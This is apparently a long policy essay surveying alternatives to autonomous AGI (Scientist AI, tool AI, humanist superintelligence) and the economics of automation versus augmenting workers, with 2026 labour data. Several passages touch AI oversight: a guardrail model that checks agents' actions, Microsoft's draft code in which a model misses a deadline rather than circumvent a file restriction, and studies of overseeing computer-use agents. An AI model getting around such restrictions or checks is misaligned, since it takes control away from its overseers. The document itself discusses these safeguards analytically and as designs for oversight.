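Scientist AI would also give up a successful training method. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, plans to train it to predict instead of using "policy learning", in which a model learns which actions bring rewards. Todd identified that kind of reinforcement learning as one of four sources of recent progress, so Scientist AI would have to become competitive some other way. Bengio's team hopes that more computing power will bring its predictions closer to the correct probabilities, making it both more accurate and safer. That would be a considerable advantage if it held for a working system.

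The Scientist AI proposal doesn't rule out superintelligence. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely.

### Changing the purpose

Two other proposals are more about what AI is for than how to build it. In *How AI Fails Us*, from 2021, Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and five co-authors object to a vision of AI that competes with people, acts without their oversight and concentrates resources in a few hands. They want many projects that complement people's abilities, involve them in decisions and support different communities. In Taiwan's online consultations, for example, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike, then picks out statements that win support in every group. This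 fairly simple software helps people reach an agreement without proposing one for them.

Research with many goals loses the advantages of a single target, such as comparable results and pooled spending. Small projects could share a general model, but then they would depend on whoever trained it.

Microsoft has adopted some of the same language. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes systems that start from particular problems, are usually specific to one domain and have limited autonomy. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". Fortune (2025) called the label a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta, while Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft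 intended to catch up with them in the race to build AGI.

Suleyman's own examples show how hard it is to keep to one domain. One is an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, act and be productive, which is about as general as a product can be. Another is medical diagnosis, where he reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap is wider than it would be in a hospital. Microsoft's best result came from attaching MAI-DxO to o3, a general model from OpenAI. MAI-DxO organised the questions and tests, and o3 supplied most of the knowledge and reasoning.

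Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. For example, a model must miss a deadline if it can finish a report on time only by getting around a restriction on a file. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the code will guide development in 2027 and beyond. Such rules limit a model's autonomy but hardly affect how general it is, so Microsoft could apply them to an AGI as easily as to a diagnostic tool.

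### Did researchers discover generality or choose it?

Defenders of general AI have a good reply to all these designs, which is that specialised methods have repeatedly lost to general ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that made good use of more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better.

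Sutton's argument is about general *methods*, though, and a general method can produce a narrow machine. Deep Blue, one of his examples, could only play chess. His essay is a serious objection to the approach of Belova and colleagues, who want experts to write down the concepts of each field, but a much weaker objection to specialised systems that learn from data.

The evidence for general *systems* came from language models. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict the next word, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Until then, researchers had usually trained or adapted a separate model for each task. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained a language model on a mixture of financial and general text, and later that year other researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, beat it on several financial tests. GPT-4 was probably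 far more expensive to train, so its breadth doesn't fully explain the result. Still, a bank choosing between the two would have had little reason to care why GPT-4 was better.

Even narrow jobs can require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task, and that fairly small AI systems can do it reasonably well, but that making it safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, safe driving requires knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road. He suggests a compromise in which developers use perhaps half of a limited computing budget for general training and half for a narrow range of skills.

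In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that autonomous systems, or agents, will outcompete tools for two reasons. They are more useful, because nobody has to approve each step. If a system makes 10,000 small decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes more than 83 hours. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to spend their computing time. For example, a system that can ask for a blood test will diagnose better than one that has only the patient's existing records.

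A tool can get much of the second advantage by recommending the blood test and leaving a doctor to order it. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about science: a system that estimates its own uncertainty can calculate which experiment would be most informative, without an agent trained to seek rewards. The first advantage is harder to match because it comes from removing the person. Software could do the checking instead, which is the purpose of the Scientist AI guardrail, but the system it checks would then be an agent.

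Researchers discovered that breadth helps. Few people in 2015 expected a machine to learn arithmetic from next-word prediction. Autonomy is more a matter of choice, because companies add it for customers who value speed and low labour costs, and they can decide how much to add to each product.

### AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs

The most famous success of specialised AI is AlphaFold, which DeepMind developed to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold came close to laboratory accuracy for most proteins, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million of them. Two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold can't discuss its predictions or decide which protein to study. According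 to Aguirre's figure, it took about a 100,000th of the computing that GPT-4 did.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of that year's six problems in their ordinary wording, within the contest's time limit. Google had given this version extra training in mathematics, so it was partly specialised.

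The proofs of late 2026 are far harder:

- **OpenAI** reported in October that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, by the following day. OpenAI attributed it to "models" in the plural. They are probably general, since Greg Brockman says the company wants to build one system for everything.
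- **Anthropic** posted a five-page paper on 2 December that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every operator of a standard kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller subspace into itself. The answer is no. According to the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper carries the signature of Claude, the name of Anthropic's general models.
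- **Google DeepMind** proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. The underlying model was general, but the arrangement of agents was built for research and had an expert in charge.

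Outsiders can't test these unreleased models, so they can't tell how much extra mathematical training the models had. But in all three cases, a model that was general, or probably general in OpenAI's case, did the creative part, and proof-checking software then checked the main results.

AlphaFold and the proofs also suggest when specialised and general systems each do best. AlphaFold had well over 100,000 known protein shapes to learn from, and its task was the same for every new protein. An open conjecture has no solved examples of the same question, and its proof may need ideas from distant parts of mathematics. A specialised system should do well when there are many measured answers to one kind of question, as in weather forecasting or reading X-rays. Generality helps most when nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will need.

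General models' lead in mathematics is awkward for Belova and colleagues. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous concepts to learn from. The proofs are consistent with that, but small specialist models trained on formal concepts should also have had their best chance in mathematics. The researchers' argument about cost still holds, because a hospital that needs to check drug interactions doesn't need a machine that can also settle mathematical conjectures.

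The form claim combines generality with autonomy and replacing people, but the mathematical results support only generality. The models worked through long problems with little or no human help, which is a kind of autonomy, but they produced written proofs for people and computers to check. A system could find such a proof without being able to send an email or spend money. Mathematicians can use such a system to answer their own questions, just as biologists use AlphaFold. So powerful AI will probably be general for many purposes, but it doesn't have to be an autonomous substitute for people.

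### Who is building the alternatives?

Most of these aims have far less money behind them than AGI. LawZero has grown fastest. When it launched in June 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and planned to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026). That month Nvidia donated computing power, which LawZero will use to train and test parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero C$300 million, according to Riehl (2026), though LawZero's own announcement says "up to" that amount (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada.

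Even the full amount is less than 0.05% of the $700 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026, mostly on computing. Investors will fund unusual methods that could make AI more capable. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old. The company aims to build AI that copes better with the real world than ChatGPT does. LeCun's method differs from that of ChatGPT's makers, though he may share their goal.

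| Aim | Is it a distinct technical programme? | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Yes, with different data and training | LawZero, with two governments' backing |
| Societies of specialists | Yes, with small models and explicit concepts | A research group at Princeton |
| AI services | Partly, as a way of arranging ordinary models | Companies that use parts of the idea |
| Tool AI | Partly; mostly a limit on combining abilities | Campaigners, and the makers of many narrow products |
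| Pluralism | No, a policy on what to fund and who decides | Scattered academic and public projects |
| Humanist superintelligence | Mostly a policy on control and use | Microsoft |

The field has other aims, and at least two of them would give researchers different technical work. Microsoft has the resources to pursue almost any of them. It moved its AI division's chief scientist and other senior researchers to Suleyman's team, which has its own cluster of advanced chips. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains if OpenAI does well in the race that Suleyman rejects. Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe models may be able to move faster, and says that solving this will take coordination among companies and governments.

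LawZero's staff told Patriquin that they might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, but their immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. Bengio's team has always presented this as a fallback in case society builds AGI agents anyway. If the guardrail works, those agents will be safer and therefore easier to sell, and LawZero, the best-funded alternative to AGI, will have removed one of the main reasons for not building it.

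## Do markets favour replacing workers over assisting them?

Investors put far more money into AGI than into any of its rivals. This may be because a machine that replaces people is worth more than one that helps them. But taxes, bargaining and habit may also make replacing workers more profitable for a company than it is valuable to society. If so, the money behind AGI would be poor evidence that powerful AI has to replace people, and governments could change where that money goes.

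### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that replacing workers shifts power as well as money. Employees who know how to do something a company needs can bargain for better pay and a say in decisions, because the company can't do the work without them. Nobody can buy that knowledge outright, and no single person could hold all the knowledge it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so many people keep some power. But a company can own, copy and sell software, so an insurer whose AI system settles claims no longer has to bargain with claims handlers.

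Workers remain indispensable if machines augment their work, but not if machines automate it. The owners of a fully automated economy could still share its proceeds, but people living on a share would have no labour to withhold if the owners decided to cut it. The owners could also turn their wealth into political power. Brynjolfsson's trap is the resulting situation, in which people without power cannot improve their position.

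He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, including shepherding, pottery and bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure. But their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most economic value since then has come from new goods rather than from making existing goods more cheaply. This is a good argument against aiming only to copy existing jobs, but a weaker one against AGI, since a machine that can settle open questions in mathematics could presumably help to invent new goods too.

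Brynjolfsson gives reasons why researchers, managers and lawmakers all favour automation anyway. Researchers know that a human ability is possible because people have it, so copying it is a safer project for a graduate student than attempting something nobody has done. Managers see wages as their largest cost, and they find it easier to test a machine that takes over one task than to redesign a business. His counterexample is Amazon, where Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookshop, with a far wider choice of books and customer reviews, rather than using robot cashiers to make existing bookshops slightly cheaper to run.

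Lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital, and this difference in rates creates an incentive to automate. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second generates far less tax. Part of that gap exists because the second venture pays no wages to tax, and that part would remain even if the rates were equal.

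### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn a guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training.

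Their main example is aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft maintenance technicians (AMTs) in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for this work:

- **Aviation Maintenance Automator:** cameras and sensors on a hard hat let the system guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. Its developers hope that robots will eventually do the physical work too.
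- **AMT Assistant:** a trained technician uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data. The system suggests tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases.
- **AMT Liftoff:** the system teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, first in simulation and then with advice on the job.

They sort technologies into five categories by their effect on workers' tasks.

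| Category | What changes | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Workers do their existing tasks better or faster | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Existing machines get better or cheaper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Automation | Machines take over workers' tasks | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Less expert workers take on experts' tasks | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
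| New task-creating | Workers do tasks that didn't exist before | Rises | Rises |

A powered wrench is labour-augmenting, and a faster model of the same wrench is capital-augmenting. Both let a technician do more in an hour, but airlines may not want twice as many inspections just because technicians can do them twice as fast. If the price of an inspection falls by a larger percentage than the number of inspections rises, technicians earn less.

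The Automator is a form of automation. Airlines would stop paying for skills they no longer needed, so technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish this kind of automation from the kind that only saves labour. Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI with a long strike in 2023 because it threatened to do the writing that studios paid them for.

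The Assistant is harder to classify. It creates new tasks by helping technicians solve rare and complicated problems, but it also levels expertise by letting novices do work that once took long experience. Ride-hailing apps similarly let newcomers drive for a living without knowing the streets. The average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, but millions of other people got work they evidently preferred to their alternatives.

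Only new task creation is good for workers on every measure in the table. It gives people work that machines don't do and that requires expertise that is scarce because it is new. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is the main reason automation hasn't driven labour's share of income towards zero. In the United States, that share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

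After 1980, however, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs. That did little to help clerks and factory workers without degrees, whose jobs automation was eliminating. New tasks can therefore benefit workers as a whole without helping the people who most need them.

Acemoglu and colleagues call Liftoff unequivocally pro-worker because it threatens almost nobody's existing job. But the growth of spaceflight creates the new tasks, and Liftoff only helps more people learn to do them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that in a few years today's trainees may be unhappy about a Liftoff II that trains their competitors. The same software would then count as levelling expertise, so its category depends on the labour market as well as on what the tool does.

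### Why companies might choose badly

A tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the expert can catch them, whereas a tool that replaces the expert has to be right almost every time. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in most expert work, much as Licklider hoped in 1960, and they ask why companies aren't investing accordingly. They have only anecdotal evidence of this underinvestment and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist. They also accept that assisting tools may be less profitable than they suppose. If Mechanize's founders are right that tools that replace workers always win out over tools that assist them, there is no market failure to explain.

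Their best explanation concerns bargaining. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a successful product can often earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Suppose, for illustration, that a product brings in $100 million a year, of which the workers get $40 million and the owners $60 million. A tool that makes the workers replaceable might reduce the total to $95 million but cut their pay to $30 million, leaving $65 million for the owners. Owners can therefore gain from a tool that makes the business less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. Managers may also automate to weaken a union.

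Companies also don't pay for the harm that job losses do outside the workplace, so they have no reason to count it when they compare their wage bill with the price of software. Brynjolfsson points out that when people lose the chance to earn a living, their community suffers too, for example from crime and addiction.

Leading AI developers have their own incentives to favour automation, because they already know how to build automation software and sell it to businesses. Start-ups that want to sell to these developers, or be acquired by them, tend to develop products that fit their automation business. Tools that assist workers but need years of investment then have to compete with automation that is ready now, which is a case of path dependence.

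Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology. They think AI researchers put AGI above every other goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to develop an assistant that AGI would make obsolete.

This has some historical support, since researchers took up the aim of AGI before investors did. But Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AGI was distant, and that became harder to defend over the rest of the year. Having an expert catch models' mistakes also becomes less valuable as the models become more reliable, though Astra's modest score on AutomationBench suggests that they still make plenty of mistakes in office work.

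### How a tax can reverse a choice

Suppose an airline must choose between two tools that get the same maintenance done, one that assists its mechanics and one that replaces most of them. The figures here are invented. The replacing tool costs $10,000 a year more before tax, but it returns aircraft to service sooner, which saves passengers time worth $10,000 a year that the airline can't charge for. The two tools are therefore equally valuable to society, assuming the mechanics who leave find equally useful work. Taxes don't affect that comparison, because they only move money from the airline to the government.

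| Annual cost to the airline | Assisting tool | Replacing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics' pay | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Software | $100,000 | $510,000 |
| Total before tax | $700,000 | $710,000 |
| Total with 15% tax on both | $805,000 | $816,500 |
| Total with 25% tax on pay, 5% on software | $855,000 | $785,500 |

The airline saves $11,500 by choosing the assisting tool when tax rates are equal, but saves $69,500 by choosing the replacing tool when they are unequal, although neither tool has improved. The difference in tax rates changes the airline's choice only when the tools' costs are fairly close. If the replacing tool's software cost $600,000, the airline would pay $880,000 for that option even at the unequal rates, so it would keep its mechanics.

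Acemoglu and colleagues say that the US tax code puts a much heavier burden on hiring people than on investing in algorithms to automate their work. An old argument for taxing capital lightly is that heavier taxes discourage investment and so leave future workers with less equipment. Brynjolfsson acknowledges that taxing wages more lightly than capital income would reverse this classic result. Equal rates on wages and capital income are easier to defend than lower rates on wages.

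### Policies to steer AI

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, including equal marginal taxes on labour, equipment and software. Another is for governments to use their buying power to ask for tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and governments pay for 92% of spending on schools. The precedent is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. About 10% of hospitals had them before the law, and nearly all did within a decade. Governments can evidently speed up the adoption of a technology, but many doctors complain about the hours they now spend filling in those records, so the precedent is less encouraging as evidence that governments can help workers this way.

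The government would need to hire AI experts to do this well. Acemoglu and colleagues also want it to fund research on collaboration between people and AI, run prize competitions, and stop dominant companies from buying or undercutting their rivals. Federal spending on AI research was nearly $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. That is less than 0.5% of what four technology companies planned to spend in 2026, so tax and government purchasing are probably more powerful than research funding.

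The remaining proposals concern workers' rights. Unions and other groups would have more say in how employers use AI, including for surveillance. Workers would have some legal control over their expertise, so that a company couldn't freely train an employee's replacement on that employee's work. Governments would relax licensing rules, for example to let nurse practitioners with good AI tools do more of what doctors do. The licensing proposal fits awkwardly with the five categories because it encourages expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't consider unambiguously pro-worker.

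### Can anyone tell in advance?

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in their definition of pro-worker technology. Such technology is supposed to expand workers' abilities and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Gans compares this with literacy. The few people who could read and write did very well until universal schooling took away their advantage. Under the five categories, education would have mixed effects on workers, yet nobody objects to it on those grounds.

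Gans raises the same problem with an AI aid for teachers, which Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop. It might make skilled teachers more effective or enable many more people to teach well, which would level expertise. Since nobody can be sure beforehand which will happen, he thinks economists should start by looking for something the market fails to price, as it failed to price pollution from fossil fuels. He calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to any such failure.

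Acemoglu and colleagues had partly answered Gans's complaint in their paper. They write that a technology can fail their pro-worker test and still be good for society, so they could accept that universal schooling was excellent and also bad for scribes' wages. But if pro-worker technology isn't always desirable, a government needs a further reason to promote it. Rents and unequal taxes provide one, since either can lead a company to choose a tool that is worse for society. Gans's complaint is fair about some of the nine policies, such as building AI expertise in government, but not about equal tax rates.

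One of the paper's examples supports him on prediction. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with a camera. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same, and say the difference lies in the designers' intentions. They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance. A subsidy for such software could therefore pay for either assistance or surveillance.

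In 2023, the economics writer Noah Smith responded to earlier work by Acemoglu and Johnson by arguing that it is hard to predict which technologies will help workers. In Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, he asks the reader to imagine being given a list of future inventions in 1870, such as cars, electricity and telephones, and having to decide which would help workers. Cars would eliminate jobs with horses and create jobs in factories, but Smith argues that nobody could have calculated the balance, even with modern economic methods. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Smith cites this as a failed forecast, and there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists in 2022.

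Prediction is still possible despite Hinton's mistake. Brynjolfsson notes that radiologists have 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. In an earlier study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. Anyone who had counted a radiologist's tasks in 2016 could have seen why hospitals would still need radiologists, at least for a while.

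The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which favours free markets, sides with Gans. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack the specialised and up-to-date knowledge of people who run businesses. Cash machines looked likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. GPS helped to launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. Governments that design technology around today's jobs may prevent new ones from appearing. Banks have since cut many teller jobs as customers moved to banking by phone, which makes the technology's effects look even less predictable but also makes the example less reassuring.

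Neither Brynjolfsson nor Acemoglu and colleagues want officials to pick winning products. Acemoglu and colleagues would have the government set goals and let competitors try to meet them, though they doubt that the failure of many publicly funded firms would be politically tolerable in the United States. Brynjolfsson accepts that it is hard in practice to tell whether a tool complements workers or replaces them, so he prefers broad incentives for training and employment to rules about particular technologies. Equal tax rates require no forecast, because the tax authority doesn't need to know which kind of tool it is taxing. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest against targeted subsidies and very weak against equal tax rates.

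### Sharing the income afterwards

Smith would leave the direction of invention alone and prepare to share the proceeds. Governments could set up a simple cash benefit for nearly everyone now, and raise it quickly if AI destroyed jobs or wages. The tax rate on company profits could rise automatically whenever labour's share of income fell too low, with the money funding the benefit. These measures respond to what has happened, so they don't depend on forecasts.

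Smith also wants stronger unions. Dockworkers' unions in the United States oppose automated ports, but those in Rotterdam reluctantly accepted them after reaching an agreement that dockworkers would still have work. German unions, which have seats in boardrooms, also tend to support automation. Smith thinks workers with a long-term stake in a company have less reason to fight new machines.

Brynjolfsson doubts that compensation can be relied on, citing the example of free trade. Economists advised governments to open up trade and use part of the gains to compensate the people it hurt, but the winners became more powerful and reneged on the compensation. Smith's automatic tax partly addresses this problem, because legislators could pass it while workers still had bargaining power. But later legislators could repeal it, and a dockworkers' union has less bargaining power once a port can run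 without dockworkers.

AEI also supports safety nets and training, but expects AI to make workers more productive and wages to rise "eventually". That could take a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century as factories took over their work. British wages did eventually rise, largely because railways and new industries needed new kinds of expertise.

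### The labour market in 2026

The labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7% in American businesses outside farming in the third quarter, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports a similar low for the whole economy.

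AI can't have started this decline in labour's share of income. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) describes a sharp fall from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a stable decade after the Great Recession, and another fall since the pandemic, which began more than two years before ChatGPT launched. The paper finds that technology played some part in the latest fall, and finds less evidence that companies simply gained market power. But "technology" covers far more than AI, and the two explanations overlap, since new technology can also give a company market power.

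U.S. productivity has grown well, but not extraordinarily. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are erratic, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to that quarter. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

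Workers got only part of the gain, since their hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation. Widespread automation could produce this pattern, but so could a loss of bargaining power for other reasons, and the figures don't show which tools companies bought. Total hours worked rose 0.2%, so AI hasn't yet reduced the overall amount of work.

Surveys of employers also show little sign of mass replacement. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. The survey covers only one region, and the number of job cuts could understate the harm because it doesn't include trainees whom companies have stopped hiring.

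Call centres should show early signs of workers being replaced, because chatbots answer many of the same questions as call centre staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. By its count, employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters in which that never happened. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. They have since stalled or shrunk, while other office work has kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have affected both, so the comparison makes AI a more likely cause but doesn't prove that it is responsible.

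Other reports describe continued growth. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call-centre employment as still rising rapidly. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) notes that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding. The Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services, so the industry could grow even if its call centres didn't. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to poorer ones while the worldwide total falls. But neither explanation fully reconciles Rogelberg's report with Revelio Labs' finding that call centres in middle-income countries have stopped growing.

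Better-paid office work is growing in those middle-income countries, but few former call-centre workers get it. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Most former call-centre workers, like American clerks and factory workers in the 1980s, do not benefit from the new work.

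## How would AI be built to assist people, and does it do better than AI alone?

Even with equal taxes on workers and software, companies would have little reason to keep people on if the tools for assisting them were poor, so somebody has to work out how to build good ones. Employers will also want to know whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. If it doesn't help to have the person, it may be cheaper to do without them.

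### Agents that people can work with

Unger and Narayanan, who want to revive augmentation as a branch of AI research, think most current agents make poor partners because they are black boxes. Developers judge them by their final output, and users often can't see or follow the steps that led to it. "White-box" agents would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person could step in halfway. For example, if an agent overvalues a company but shows that it assumed growth of 8% a year, an accountant can change that to 3% and have the agent redo the rest, whereas with a black box she could only reject the answer and start again.

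To learn to work this way, a model needs records of how people do their jobs, but most jobs leave behind only a finished product. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, may be able to produce a similar picture, but it can't take a painter through the steps. Software is the main exception, because programmers publish repositories that record how their code changed. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce programs only in the form that computers run. Programmers in that world would have struggled to inspect or correct the agents' work, so the agents would have replaced them instead of helping them.

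Companies have begun collecting records of other kinds of work. Some start-ups, such as Mercor, specialise in this, and Meta studies its own employees. Unger and Narayanan say the purpose is often automation, but that the same records could help to build white-box agents. To build them, developers would also have to reward clear and accurate accounts of the work during training, then test whether people who read those accounts catch more mistakes.

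*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual records of its actions cumbersome. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less.

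Unger and Narayanan also want agents that respond fast enough for live work. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, you would be delegating to him rather than having a conversation. But Todd named more time to think as one of four causes of models' recent progress, so a faster agent may be less capable. Engineers might avoid this tradeoff by pairing a quick model that talks to the user with a slower one that works in the background. To train the pair, they would need recordings of people working together live, including the interruptions, and their tests would have to account for the time users spend waiting.

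AI has better records of human work in coding than in any other field, yet AI coding researchers have paid little attention to users. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for ranking agents by how many hard problems they solve on their own. Even when an agent's solution is correct, it tends to be longer than the reference solution, so it takes more work to check. Wang and colleagues want researchers to measure four other qualities, each requiring something the field lacks.

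| Quality | What to measure | What researchers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | How closely the agent's version of the task matches what the user meant | Open records of programmers' conversations with agents |
| Responding to direction | Whether the work changes as the user intended after an intervention | Ways to identify the moments when a user would want to decide |
| Ease of checking | How often the user's verdict on the output is right | Evidence that is easier to judge than code and automatic tests |
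| Learning from use | How much the agent improves over successive sessions | Benchmarks in which one task affects the next |

Suppose a user asks for a personal website. A good AI partner would ask whether she wants a dark or a light design before starting, show her each page as it works, and remember next month that she prefers dark. Current benchmarks reward none of this. One popular benchmark includes 850 tasks from the same software project, but solving the earlier tasks doesn't help an agent with the later ones. Automatic tests of the code don't replace the user's judgment either. When the same AI writes both a program and its tests, the user has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted.

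Studying real users is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues would also train agents with simulated ones. But models told to act like humans tend to be too cooperative, and they all behave much alike, whereas real people change their minds and forget to mention things. Companies with popular products have better data. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, studied users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions, more than 400 million a day, and learned that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content. University researchers rarely have access to data on that scale.

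Researchers at the largest companies are working on similar ideas. *Human Agent Framework* (2025), from Microsoft, proposes that people and agents share an explicit record of how they work, covering the problem, the workflow, the operations, the environment and their reflections on how the work went. People or agents could then suggest changes to the process as well as the product. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, propose training models specifically to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They present this as a safer and more achievable goal than AI that improves itself.

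### Scoring people and AI together

Developers improve what benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks test a model without human help. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, therefore propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The name comes from chess, where a "centaur" is a person playing with a computer's help.

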